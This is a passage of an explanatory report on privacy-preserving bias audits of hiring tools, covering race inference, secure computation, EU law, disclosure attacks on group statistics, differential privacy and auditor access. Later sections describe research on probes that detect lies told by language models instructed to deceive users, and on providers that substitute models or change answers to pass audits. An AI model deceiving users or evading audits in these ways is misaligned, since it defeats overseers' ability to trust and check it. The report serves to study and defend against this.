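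The upward error may be unusually large here because the premiums in this dataset vary only by ZIP code, age and sex. It would probably be smaller for a hiring tool that ignores addresses. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) found that BISG generally understates disparities. The paper's correction reduced the error by up to 84% in estimates of racial differences in party registration in North Carolina. The correction assumes that surnames do not affect the outcome among people of the same race with the same address and other known characteristics. That assumption would be false for a hiring tool that penalises unfamiliar names.

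An auditor who relies on inferred race often can't tell whether the measured gap is too large or too small. It is safer to publish a range of gaps consistent with the data. Xin and colleagues think such results should serve as a diagnostic, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

American authorities have nevertheless relied on estimates of race in important cases. In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million over racial disparities in car loans, in a case that used inferred race. Republican congressional staff called the method "junk science". The Justice Department later settled with Meta over housing advertisements, and the independent reviewer, Guidehouse, checked Meta's results by sex and estimated race.

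### Using a labelled test set

Auditors can avoid the problem by running the tool on a labelled test set, a fixed collection of records in which each person's group is already known. For example, they might recruit volunteers who submit a CV and state their ethnicity. Auditors can reuse the set for many tools, and a vendor can use it before any employer has bought the product. However, the volunteers may not resemble a particular employer's applicants. Auditors can also generate artificial records, but He and colleagues warn that these carry over biases from the data they are modelled on.

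### Keeping group data from the audited organisation

Applicants have good reason not to want the people who build or use the tool to hold data on which group they belong to. In finance, a separate compliance team often holds these data instead. In the arrangement that Hamman and colleagues describe, the team also decides which other fields the developers may see. The developers submit a model and get back a figure such as the statistical parity gap. They can then discard a biased model without seeing anyone's race, although carefully chosen queries can reveal it. The team still works for the audited organisation, so applicants have to trust the company to keep the team separate from the developers.

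A trusted intermediary is an outside body that holds the group data or does the matching. Airbnb had an outside partner estimate race for Project Lighthouse, which measured how often Airbnb hosts accept guests of different perceived races. Xin and colleagues consider intermediaries more transparent and statistically reliable than inference in many cases, but that advantage depends on the intermediary having self-reported data. People also have to trust the intermediary, and job seekers surveyed by He and colleagues trusted research centres more than commercial companies.

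### Adding up numbers that nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other the data. One method splits each answer into random-looking pieces called secret shares.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of three rejected applicants are women. Each applicant splits their answer, 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, into two shares, which a university and a charity have agreed to hold. The applicant sends the university a random number from 0 to 99, and sends the charity the number that makes the two add up to the answer. Totals wrap round at 100, so 101 counts as 1.

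| Applicant | Answer | University's share | Charity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| B | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Total, wrapped at 100 | 2 | 24 | 78 |

The university and the charity each announce only their total. The auditor adds 24 and 78 to get 102, which wraps round to 2, so two of the three are women. The university can't learn anything from A's 37, because a man would have been just as likely to send it. But if the university and the charity collude, they can add 37 and 64 and discover that A is a woman.

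The Boston Women's Workforce Council already uses secure computation to measure pay gaps by sex and race without employers disclosing their private data. Meta (2021) announced a scheme for studying race on Instagram that would split survey answers into secret shares. The polling firm YouGov would survey users, and three universities and the company Oasis Labs would hold the shares. According to Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy*, nobody can recover an answer without combining all the shares. But YouGov can keep the raw answers for up to 30 days, so respondents still have to trust it.

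### LinkedIn's system

LinkedIn's version uses encryption instead of secret shares. It works between two teams, a responsible AI team that tests for bias and the product team whose system is under test:

1. The responsible AI team infers race probabilities from surnames and addresses and combines them with the survey answers. It first changes some of the survey answers at random (about 5% in the 2024 version), so that nobody can be certain any one answer is real.
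2. Both teams encrypt the member IDs, each with its own key. The order of encryption makes no difference to the result, so they can match their records without seeing whose they are.
3. The product team encrypts the data on how its system treated each member. The responsible AI team weights these encrypted values by the race probabilities and adds them up without being able to read them.
4. The product team decrypts only the totals.

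In tests, the 2024 version matched and processed two tables of 20 million records in under an hour. LinkedIn has since used it to measure two of its AI ranking systems, so the technique is practical on a large scale.

It is not an independent audit, because both teams work for LinkedIn. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that encryption doesn't stop someone from running two tests that differ by a few people and comparing the totals. The company guards against this with rules, including legal approval and minimum group sizes. BISG's errors remain, and LinkedIn can check them only against its survey of self-selected respondents. In the 2024 version, the responsible AI team could read the race probabilities during the final calculation, though without names attached. Encryption also can't show that the product team supplied true figures, so an outside auditor would have to check them separately.

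### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer can audit for sex or age bias under the ordinary data protection rules, but it needs an exception to audit for ethnic bias. Consent is one exception, but it has to be freely given, and job applicants may not feel free to refuse an employer.

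The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, created another route. As adopted in 2024, it let providers (the companies that develop AI systems) process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, put this permission in a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, and to systems and models that are not high-risk. The lawmakers reasoned that deployers can cause bias too, and that a lower-risk tool for scoring permit applications can still shut people out of public services. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

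Under the final text of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, the processing has to be strictly necessary, and the organisation must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively
- limit re-use and apply state-of-the-art privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes)
- control and document who has access
- keep the data from being sent to, or accessed by, "other parties"
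- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first
- record why it needed the data

The condition against transmitting the data to other parties complicates independent audits. Article 4a gives permission to providers and deployers but does not mention auditors. An outside auditor may have to let the company run the calculations, or find another legal basis for holding the data. Secret shares might avoid this problem, but it is unclear whether sending an intermediary an unreadable share counts as transmitting the data.

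### Privacy against ignorance

Nine civil society groups opposed the extension in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They argue that pseudonymisation is too weak because advanced AI tools can easily re-identify people. They also expect sensitive data to become a normal part of AI development. In systems that are not high-risk, they expect misuse to go unnoticed because most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply to them. The EU's data protection authorities took a milder view, recommending in January 2026 that the processing remain strictly necessary and its scope clearly limited, as National Law Review reported.

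Supporters of collecting group data can reply that not knowing applicants' groups protects the company more than the applicants. The Apple Card's model did not use sex, but customers accused it of giving women lower credit limits than equally qualified men. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination. Leaving sex out of the model could not show whether the accusation was true, and comparing men's and women's limits requires knowing each customer's sex.

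Privacy is a strong objection to thousands of companies keeping permanent files on their applicants' ethnicity and health, but a much weaker one to an audit that uses the data briefly, shows the company only totals and then deletes the records. Article 4a requires deletion but does not require individual records to be kept from the company, so a company can lawfully hold them while it checks for bias. The article also does not require deployers to check, so an employer that would prefer not to know how its hiring tool treats ethnic minorities can decline to collect the data.

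## What a published group statistic can reveal about a person

Showing an employer only totals protects applicants as long as nobody can use the totals to learn about a particular person. Figures for a small group can reveal such information, and so can figures for a large group if someone can compare enough of them. People often assume that group figures are safe because they name no one, but that assumption is reasonable only for a single figure about a large group.

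A published group statistic can reveal a person's result or which group they belong to. A colleague who knows that an applicant is deaf may learn from an audit report that the hiring tool rejected them. The employer, who already knows whom the tool rejected, may learn from the same report who is deaf.

### Small groups

If only one Native American applies for a job and the tool rejects them, the report will give Native Americans a selection rate of 0%, and anyone who knows that this person applied will learn that they were rejected. A rate of 0% or 100% also reveals each person's result in a larger group, because every member had the same outcome.

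Less extreme rates can also reveal individual results, especially to other members of the group. NCES's *Statistical Methods for Protecting Personally Identifiable Information in Aggregate Reporting* (2010), a guide for American states that publish school test results, describes a school with ten Hispanic fourth-graders, one of whom reached the "proficient" level in mathematics. That child's parents know the child's score, so they can conclude that the other nine did not reach that level.

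British guidance asks organisations to imagine a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who searches public records and asks around. According to the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the intruder could be a journalist, a stalker or an estranged partner. Colleagues are a risk too, since they may recognise someone on long-term sick leave in a table of absences. The ICO doesn't count an educated guess as a disclosure, even if it is right. For example, if a tool rejects 90% of applicants over 60, a reader can guess that a particular 62-year-old was rejected. But the guess comes from a general pattern and would be much the same if that person had never applied.

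### Recovering a withheld figure

The obvious precaution is to leave small groups out of the report, but a reader can often recover them by subtraction:

| | Assessed | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 200 | 70 |
| Not disabled | 194 | 70 |
| Disabled | withheld | withheld |

The withheld row must show that 6 disabled applicants were assessed and none advanced, so the tool rejected all of them. NCES found that 38 states published school results in a form that allowed the same kind of calculation.

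Replacing the counts with ranges doesn't always hide them. In another of the guide's examples, a school reports that "40–49" pupils took a test and that 4.88%, 12.20%, 36.59% and 46.34% reached each of four levels. Of the ten possible totals, 41 fits best, with 2, 5, 15 and 19 pupils at the four levels. The same method gives the number of pupils without special education plans, and subtraction then shows that all seven pupils with such plans scored below proficient.

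The figures can also come from different reports. If a vendor publishes an audit that pools two employers' results and one employer publishes its own, a reader can subtract to get the other's.

The largest demonstration is *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2025), which rebuilt individual records from published tables even though the Census Bureau had protected the data by swapping some records between places. Critics think the bureau has exaggerated the danger of such attacks. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* argues that ordinary statistical inference can achieve similar results, and cites a simulation in which random reconstruction from national statistics was about as effective. This objection matters for claims about re-identifying millions of people, but it doesn't apply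 to the table above, where subtraction gives the withheld numbers exactly.

### Learning one person's group from two audits

Hamman and colleagues studied the opposite risk, that a bias measure reveals people's groups to someone who already knows the decisions. In their setting, the model's developers know the decisions and can't see applicants' race, but they can ask the compliance team for a model's statistical parity gap.

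Suppose the test set contains 60 white and 40 Black applicants. A model accepts 30 of the white applicants and 16 of the Black ones, so the gap is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. The developers want to know the race of one applicant whom the model rejected. They submit a second model that accepts this person and otherwise makes the same decisions:

- If the person is white, the white selection rate rises to 31 ÷ 60 and the gap grows by 1/60, or 0.017.
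- If the person is Black, the Black selection rate rises to 17 ÷ 40 and the gap shrinks by 1/40, or 0.025.

The direction of the change reveals the person's race. The developers could learn this with a single query by submitting a model that accepted only this person, but such a model would look suspicious, unlike two models that differ in one decision out of 100.

### Learning everyone's group

The developers can extend this method to the whole test set. If each white applicant has the hidden value +1/60 and each Black applicant has −1/40, the gap for any model is the sum of the hidden values of the applicants it accepts. Every answer from the compliance team therefore gives the developers an equation in those values.

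Three applicants are enough to show how this works. Two of them are white, with hidden values of +1/2, and one is Black, with a hidden value of −1. The developers don't know which is which. They test three models:

| Model accepts | Gap | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.5 | a + b = −0.5 |
| B and C | −0.5 | b + c = −0.5 |
| A and C | 1 | a + c = 1 |

The only solution is a = 0.5, b = −1 and c = 0.5, so B is the Black applicant. Hamman and colleagues prove that this method works for a test set of any size n, provided the developers can test n models whose decisions give independent equations.

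Testing 1,000 models to expose 1,000 people would be conspicuous. But if one group is small, most people share the same hidden value, and the developers only have to find the exceptions. A technique called compressed sensing does this with far fewer queries, much as a laboratory can find a few infected samples by testing mixtures of many. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to N₀ × log(n/N₀), where N₀ is the size of the smaller group and n is the total number of people.

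The researchers tested the attack on a standard dataset used to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. About 10% of the people were Black and the rest were white. The researchers made many versions of one model by adding small random changes to its scores, which left the average accuracy at about 86%. The attack revealed everyone's race with 40 queries on a test set of 100 people, and with 400 queries on a test set of 1,000. With only 300 queries on 1,000 people, it identified race with 79% accuracy, averaged over the two groups, compared with 50% for guessing.

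Other bias measures leak information about individuals in the same way. The equal opportunity gap exposes only people who have the outcome the tool is meant to predict, because it leaves out everyone else. Developers can still sort people into two groups if only the size of the gap is reported and not its direction, and the smaller group is usually easy to recognise.

### One report a year

This attack requires knowing how each model treated each person, getting exact answers, and having the compliance team use the same test set every time. Someone who reads a yearly audit report has none of these advantages. They see perhaps one gap for each pair of groups, and don't know who the applicants were or which of them the tool accepted.

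The audited organisation can infer more from a published statistic than an outsider can, because it knows the decisions. But one yearly figure gives it only one equation with hundreds of unknowns, so it will normally learn nothing certain about any individual. The risk is greater if the organisation can ask the auditor to rerun the test after each small change to the model, or if the auditor issues a corrected report after adding one late applicant.

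A format that is safe one year may be unsafe the next. The ICO gives the example of a public authority that answers a researcher's yearly request for statistics on the age, sex, religion and nationality of people in a programme. After three years the authority refuses, because the programme has shrunk, media reports have revealed more about it, and a high-profile event has given people a motive to identify the participants.

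A compliance team could defeat the equations by using a different test set from the developers, but the people in it may not resemble those the tool is used on. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, measured this effect using a model trained on Californians to predict income. The true gap between men and women was 0.01, but when the researchers tested the model on people from other states, the estimate was wrong by 0.13 on average. Drawing a fresh random sample from the same population should distort the estimate much less.

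### Withholding, rounding and merging

Minimum group sizes are the most common defence. In 2010, 39 American states withheld school results for groups of fewer than 10 pupils, seven set the minimum at 5 and the others set it higher. The publisher also has to withhold a second group so that readers can't work out the first by subtraction, and this can mean losing a lot of data. In one of NCES's examples, a school has 27 white pupils, two Native American pupils and one Black pupil, and protecting the last three means withholding the results of the other 27.

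Rounding hides small changes. With 6,000 white and 4,000 Black applicants, one extra acceptance moves the gap by at most 0.025 percentage points, which would rarely show in a figure rounded to whole points. With 60 and 40 applicants, the change usually would show. NCES also recommends hiding extreme rates. For groups of 10 to 20 pupils, a state would report any rate up to 20% as "20% or less". This suits exam results better than hiring, where selection rates are often low. If a tool accepted 5% of one small group and 15% of another, the report would show "20% or less" for both and hide a threefold difference.

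Merging categories makes individuals harder to pick out because each group is larger. To test one ranking system, Osoba and colleagues reduced LinkedIn's six racial and ethnic categories to two, with Black, Hispanic and Native American members in one and everyone else in the other. They did this mainly to detect smaller disparities. However, a system could treat Native Americans badly and still pass such a test because it treats the much larger number of Hispanic members well.

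Query limits stop developers from collecting enough equations to expose everybody, but two queries are enough to expose a targeted person. A compliance team must therefore also refuse to test pairs of models that differ on only a few people. LinkedIn bans certain measurements for a similar reason.

None of these methods guarantees privacy, because their safety depends on what the reader already knows. Zhu, Fioretto and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy and Bias Analysis of Disclosure Avoidance Systems*, note that withholding small counts does not protect people included in larger counts. They built randomised versions of withholding, swapping and merging to compare with methods that only add noise. On US census data, adding noise could give more accurate and more even-handed results for the same level of privacy.

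### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published result depends little on any one person's data. The publisher adds random noise so that, for any possible result,

probability of the result with your data ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without your data

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values protect people better. At ε = 1, your data can make a result at most 2.7 times more likely. LinkedIn uses 4.5 for its survey answers, which allows a factor of 90. Osoba and colleagues put 4.5 at the high end of the values that researchers consider strong protection on their own, and they rely on encryption and prompt deletion as well. Theorists tend to discuss values of about 1 or less, but according to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, values in practice go up to 10, and Apple has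 reported using 4 and 8.

Suppose a tool advances 8 of the 20 applicants in a group. One person's result can change that count by at most 1. The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. At ε = 1, this noise has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 people, which is 7 percentage points for a group of 20 and 0.07 percentage points for a group of 2,000.

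The noise comes on top of the chance variation that any sample has. For a true selection rate of 40%, the standard deviations in percentage points are:

| Group size | Privacy noise at ε = 1 | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.07 | 1.1 |

Even for the group of 20, the noise adds less error than the small sample does. This is a good reason to publish a noisy figure instead of withholding it, provided the report publishes few figures about the same people. If ten figures have to share a total ε of 1, each gets 0.1 and the noise is ten times larger. For the group of 20, the noise would then have a standard deviation of 71 percentage points, which makes the figure useless.

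These calculations treat the size of each group as public and hide only people's results. Hiding each person's group as well requires more noise, because a person who moves from one group to another changes two counts. Zhu and colleagues double the noise for this reason.

A company can also release one noisy dataset and let the auditor calculate as many measures from it as they like, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose. Further calculations don't weaken the privacy guarantee, because they use only data it already covers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes a way for the auditor to query the model that reveals far fewer of its individual decisions than an earlier method did. This mainly protects the model from being copied, but it also gives the auditor less information about individuals.

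Buyers of these tools should check what the guarantee covers. NIST, the US standards agency, considers differential privacy relatively mature but says a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives advice on assessing promises a vendor might make, such as that nobody could ever be re-identified. A bias report that uses noise should at least state ε, whether the guarantee protects people's results or their group membership, and how many figures share that ε.

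### Fitting the noise to the data

Hamman and colleagues also designed Attribute-Conceal, a defence against their attack. The usual Laplace method sets the noise for the worst case in any possible dataset. For the statistical parity gap, the worst case is a group of two people, where reassigning one of them to the other group can move the gap by about 0.5. A compliance team that sets its noise for this case at ε = 1 will give answers that are typically wrong by 35 percentage points, even if its own groups are large.

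With 600 people in one group and 400 in the other, reassigning one person can change the gap by at most about 0.004. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (2026) derives a simpler limit for a similar measure, 2 divided by the size of the smaller group, which gives 0.005 here. Setting the noise according to the 0.004 figure would make the amount of noise depend on the secret group data, so the amount itself could reveal something about that data.

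Attribute-Conceal uses a compromise called smooth sensitivity. It considers not only the actual dataset but also those in which one person's group is different, then two people's, and so on. For each dataset, it works out how far one further change could move the gap, and it discounts the answer more heavily the further that dataset is from the real one. The largest discounted value sets the noise, so the noise level changes only slightly when one person's group changes. For m queries, the formula is

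S = the larger of m/(N₁ + 1) + m/N₀ and e^(−ε(N₀ − 2)/6m) × (m/(n − 1) + m/2)

where N₁ is the size of the larger group. The compliance team multiplies 6S/ε by a random draw from a Cauchy distribution and adds the result to each answer.

For one query about the groups of 600 and 400 at ε = 1, the typical error falls from 35 percentage points to 2.5. But the Cauchy distribution produces extreme values fairly often, so about one answer in 16 would be wrong by more than 25 points. A simpler option for a single gap is to add Laplace noise to the two secret counts (the number of people in one group and the number of them the model accepted) and calculate the gap from the noisy counts. If the selection rates are about 50% and 40%, the error then has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

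Answering many queries is much harder. In the experiment with 100 people and 40 queries at ε = 5, Attribute-Conceal made the attack roughly as accurate as guessing. Hamman and colleagues report an average error of 0.08 in the answers, compared with 0.66 for the usual Laplace method. But if the 40 answers share that ε, their formula requires a typical error of about 21, and a gap can't exceed 1. The experiment therefore appears to have used much less noise than the guarantee requires, so it is not good evidence that a compliance team can answer dozens of queries about 100 people both accurately and privately.

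### The smallest groups

All of these defences disadvantage small groups the most. Small groups are the most likely to fall below a minimum size or be merged into a larger category, and as *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) points out, noise distorts their figures more than those of large groups. They also need protection the most, because their members are the easiest to identify. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov and Novruzova (2026) found a similar pattern in AI models trained with differential privacy, where both the privacy benefits and the loss of accuracy varied across subgroups.

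*SafeTab-P* (2025) describes how the US Census Bureau protected its 2020 census tables on detailed population groups. The Bureau added noise to the counts, then withheld those below a threshold to avoid reporting members of a group in places where it had none. As a result, the tables omit some groups that do exist in a place. The small counts that remain are too high on average, because a small group is more likely to pass the threshold when the noise is positive.

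When a bias audit leaves out a group, nobody outside the company learns how the tool treats that group's members. New York's audit law, for instance, lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. An employer loses nothing when its report omits a group, and may prefer the omission, so employers shouldn't decide which groups are too small to report.

Combining several years of data is one way to include a group that was left out because it was too small. At 20 applicants a year, five years of data cover 100 applicants, which reduces the privacy noise at ε = 1 to 1.4 percentage points and the chance variation to about 5 percentage points. But the vendor may have retrained the tool several times during those years.

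Statistical agencies have another method, small area estimation, which uses a model to improve the figures for places with few survey respondents. *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026) shows that if an agency publishes a random draw from such a model's estimates instead of the best estimate, the draw has a measurable degree of differential privacy without added noise. The researchers applied this to American surveys of poverty and smoking. It might also work for small groups of applicants, but bias auditors look for unusual results, and these models typically pull those towards the average.

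### What to publish and what to give only to a regulator

The UK Information Commissioner's Office advises organisations to take more care with public releases than with releases to a defined group. A publisher can't recall a statistic once it is public, or control what other data people combine it with. If the publisher knows who will receive the statistic, it can include more detail because it can limit use through contracts and access controls.

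A public report can usually include:

- selection rates in whole percentages and the resulting impact ratios, for groups well above the minimum size
- the approximate number of people in each group
- the name of every group whose results the auditor withheld, with the reason

NCES would go further and leave out the numbers of people. That is safer, but readers of a bias audit need those numbers to judge whether a disparity could be due to chance, so rounding them is a better compromise. In the example with six disabled applicants, the report would show that the tool advanced 35% of about 200 applicants overall and 36% of the roughly 190 who were not disabled. A reader could tell that disabled applicants did worse, but not that the tool rejected all of them.

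Exact counts, results for very small groups, detailed combinations such as older Black women, and the results of repeated tests on the same people should go only to a regulator, which can compare them across employers. If a tool normally advances 36% of applicants, it will reject all six applicants in a group of six by chance about once in 15 times, so six rejected disabled applicants at one employer prove little. If a regulator found the same result at 30 employers that used the tool, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation, even though none of the 30 could safely have published its own figures.

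## What an auditor needs to see

If a regulator found that one tool had rejected all the disabled applicants at 30 employers, it would know that something was wrong, but it would have to look beyond the selection rates to find the cause. Auditors usually want to see as much of a system as they can, which is usually more than companies want to show.

### Levels of access

Each kind of access answers a different question about the hiring tool:

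| What the auditor sees | What it can answer |
|---|---|
| Outputs only (invited or not) | Does the tool advance women less often than men? |
| Scores | Did the rejected women narrowly miss the cut-off, or score far below it? |
| Model internals | Which facts in an application lower women's scores? |
| Training data | Did the tool learn from past hiring decisions that favoured men? |
| Documentation | What did the vendor mean the tool to predict, and what did its own tests find? |
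| Logs of real use | What happened to the people who actually applied, and did recruiters ever overrule the tool? |

An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. An auditor with white-box access can also inspect the model's internals. In a neural network, these are mainly the weights, which are numbers fixed during training, and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes for each input. Grey-box access is anything in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) added the term "outside-the-box" for access to training data, documentation and other information about how a developer built and used a system.

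One kind of access does not replace another. An auditor could have every weight in the hiring tool and still not know that the employer invites only people who score 70 or more. The logs are often the most valuable for a bias audit because they record decisions about real applicants, while invented applications show only how the tool treats the cases the auditor thought of.

Documentation is the easiest thing for a company to hand over, and sometimes it is all outsiders get. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, note that researchers and civil society groups depend on companies to grant access voluntarily. Documents can reveal a bad design, such as a model trained to predict which applicants past managers liked, but they can't show that the tool works as described.

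### The 2024 argument against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of the leading AI models had mostly been black-box. They argued that this was not enough. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors guess which ones to try and tend to miss rare failures. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately, for instance to tell whether a model behaves well by itself or only because a filter catches its bad answers. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased, especially if the developer knows the tests in advance. And when a black-box audit does find a problem, the developer learns little about how to fix it.

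Their example of what access to a model's internals adds is sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who only reads the answers has to collect examples and look for a pattern. An auditor with access to the activations, the values the model computes internally, can test whether they distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, the model is unlikely to pander to either group. The same test would also work for the hiring tool. If nobody can work out an applicant's sex from the activations, the tool probably isn't using sex or a close proxy for it.

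*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argued that auditors need at least black-box access, because it yields evidence of how the system actually behaves, works for any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum an auditor needs may not be enough. But neither paper measured how much an auditor gains from each further level of access.

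### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure it. They simulated the auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, that receives information about a model and has to reach a verdict on it. They varied three resources:

- access, from the model's final answer to the raw score behind it and then its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output
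- data, the number of queries or responses available to the probe
- compute, the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the probe

The fairness task was to estimate a model's statistical parity gap. The researchers trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers on artificial data, each with five inputs, one of which was the person's group. The training rewarded some classifiers for treating the two groups differently and penalised others for it, which produced a wide range of gaps. They measured each true gap on 10,000 separate records. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers, tuned it on 242 and tested it on the other 253. The probe had between 500 and 200,000 parameters and used between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate, half from each group.

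In the manipulation task, the probe had to detect dishonest answers from another 1,500 small classifiers. An answer was honest if it was the model's response to the query, and dishonest if it was the model's response to a different input, chosen to give the opposite outcome with similar confidence.

The last task was to detect lies told by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the lies came from an exercise in which the model was instructed to deceive the user about simple facts.

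For manipulation and lies, the researchers measured success by the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. This probability is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

| Task | More access | More data | More compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gap | Error falls by 1–3 percentage points | Error falls by 4–10 points, with larger probes | Error falls by 2–10 points |
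| Detecting manipulation | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | Score rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, and barely after that | Score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Score rises by 0.035 at most |

Data and compute therefore mattered more than access for estimating a fairness gap, while access mattered more for detecting manipulation. A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone and mainly needs enough of them to limit sampling error.

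In the manipulation task, the probe could not detect deception from yes-or-no answers alone, however many queries it had, because "rejected" is a plausible answer to almost any application. Access to the hidden layers helped because they carry traces of the input, and those traces didn't match the query. When the researchers substituted answers less carefully, the raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection.

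Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another, but the lie detection results show the limits of this. The probe scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer.

These numbers should not go into a regulation. The data in the first two tasks were synthetic, and a real hiring tool may use hundreds of facts about each applicant instead of five. The researchers also trained the probe on more than a thousand similar models whose true gaps they knew, and no real auditor has such models. The benefit of compute may be largely a product of this design, because an auditor with real records can calculate a gap with two divisions and a subtraction. Many of the figures also come from the best of 64 runs. When the researchers tested the lie detectors on kinds of lies not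 used in training, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

The qualitative finding about fairness is more secure because it follows from the definition of the gap. But the experiment tested only how well an auditor can measure a gap. An auditor looking for the cause of a gap still has good reason to ask for the system's internals and training data.

### When the audited system is not the one in use

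An audit does little for applicants if the system that scores their applications differs from the one audited. The difference may have an innocent cause, such as the vendor retraining the model or the employer changing the cut-off. A company that hosts a model may also substitute a cheaper, compressed copy. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, among tested services offering Meta's Llama models, a third deviated from the published weights.

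A company may also act differently because it knows someone is checking. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters investigation into Meta's public library of advertisements. Japanese regulators were searching the library for scams. Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators saw fewer scams, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on its advertisers.

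Bias audits are vulnerable to changed answers because a few can decide the result. In a test set of 200 men and 200 women, each changed answer moves the gap between the groups by half a percentage point, so changing two is enough to hide a one-point gap.

Unannounced sampling is the simplest remedy. The auditor resubmits some of the test applications through an ordinary customer's account and compares the answers. To hide a 10-point gap in the same test set, a company would have to change at least 20 of the 400 answers. If it can't tell which applications the auditor will check, 50 checks have about a 92% chance of including a changed answer. For a one-point gap, the chance is only 22%.

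Godinot and colleagues propose to improve these odds by making the company answer many more applications than the audit needs. A cryptographic method called private information retrieval then lets the auditor collect the answers it wants without the company learning which ones. A company that doesn't know which answers count has to falsify many more of them to be confident of passing, and so is more likely to be caught. The method requires no changes to the model.

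An auditor can compare answers in this way without access to the system's internals. This qualifies the finding by Goyal and colleagues, whose probe had to assess each answer on its own. But some tools built on language models give different answers to the same application, so a single mismatch doesn't prove manipulation.

An auditor can also use logs, picking past decisions at random and rerunning the audited model on the same applications to see whether the scores match. This works only if the log is complete, so the auditor should compare it with a record the vendor doesn't control, such as the employer's own list of applicants. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a stronger version in which the vendor and the customer sign a coded record of each query when it happens. An auditor can later collect and spot-check these records, which the vendor can't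 change without detection.

### Proving fairness without showing the model

If the vendor won't let the auditor see its model, it can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For the hiring tool, it could work like this:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment to its model, a short code computed from the weights. The code reveals nothing about them, but the vendor can't later produce a different model that fits it.
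2. The auditor draws a fresh set of applications from people whose groups it knows, and sends it to the vendor.
3. The vendor runs the model on these applications and constructs a proof that the committed model has a gap of, say, less than 5 percentage points.
4. The auditor checks the proof, without seeing the weights.
5. When real people apply, the vendor attaches a proof to each score that it came from the same committed model.

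To construct the proof, the vendor writes the whole calculation as a long list of equations that link each intermediate value to the next, then answers random challenges about the equations. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a false calculation will fail these challenges with overwhelming probability, so the auditor doesn't have to repeat the calculation.

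The proof shows only that one model had a small gap on one set of applications. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the gap may be larger for other applicants. The order of the first two steps therefore matters. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that passing on test data the vendor knew beforehand doesn't guarantee similar behaviour on fresh data, and recommends test data that are independent of the model and its training.

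Without the last step, the proof also doesn't show which model scores real applicants. Even with it, the employer can change the cut-off afterwards, or a recruiter can ignore the score. The cryptography can't verify that the auditor recorded people's groups correctly or that the tool's criteria are relevant to the job. A vendor that advertises a "proof of fairness" should at least state the measure, the threshold and who chose the test data.

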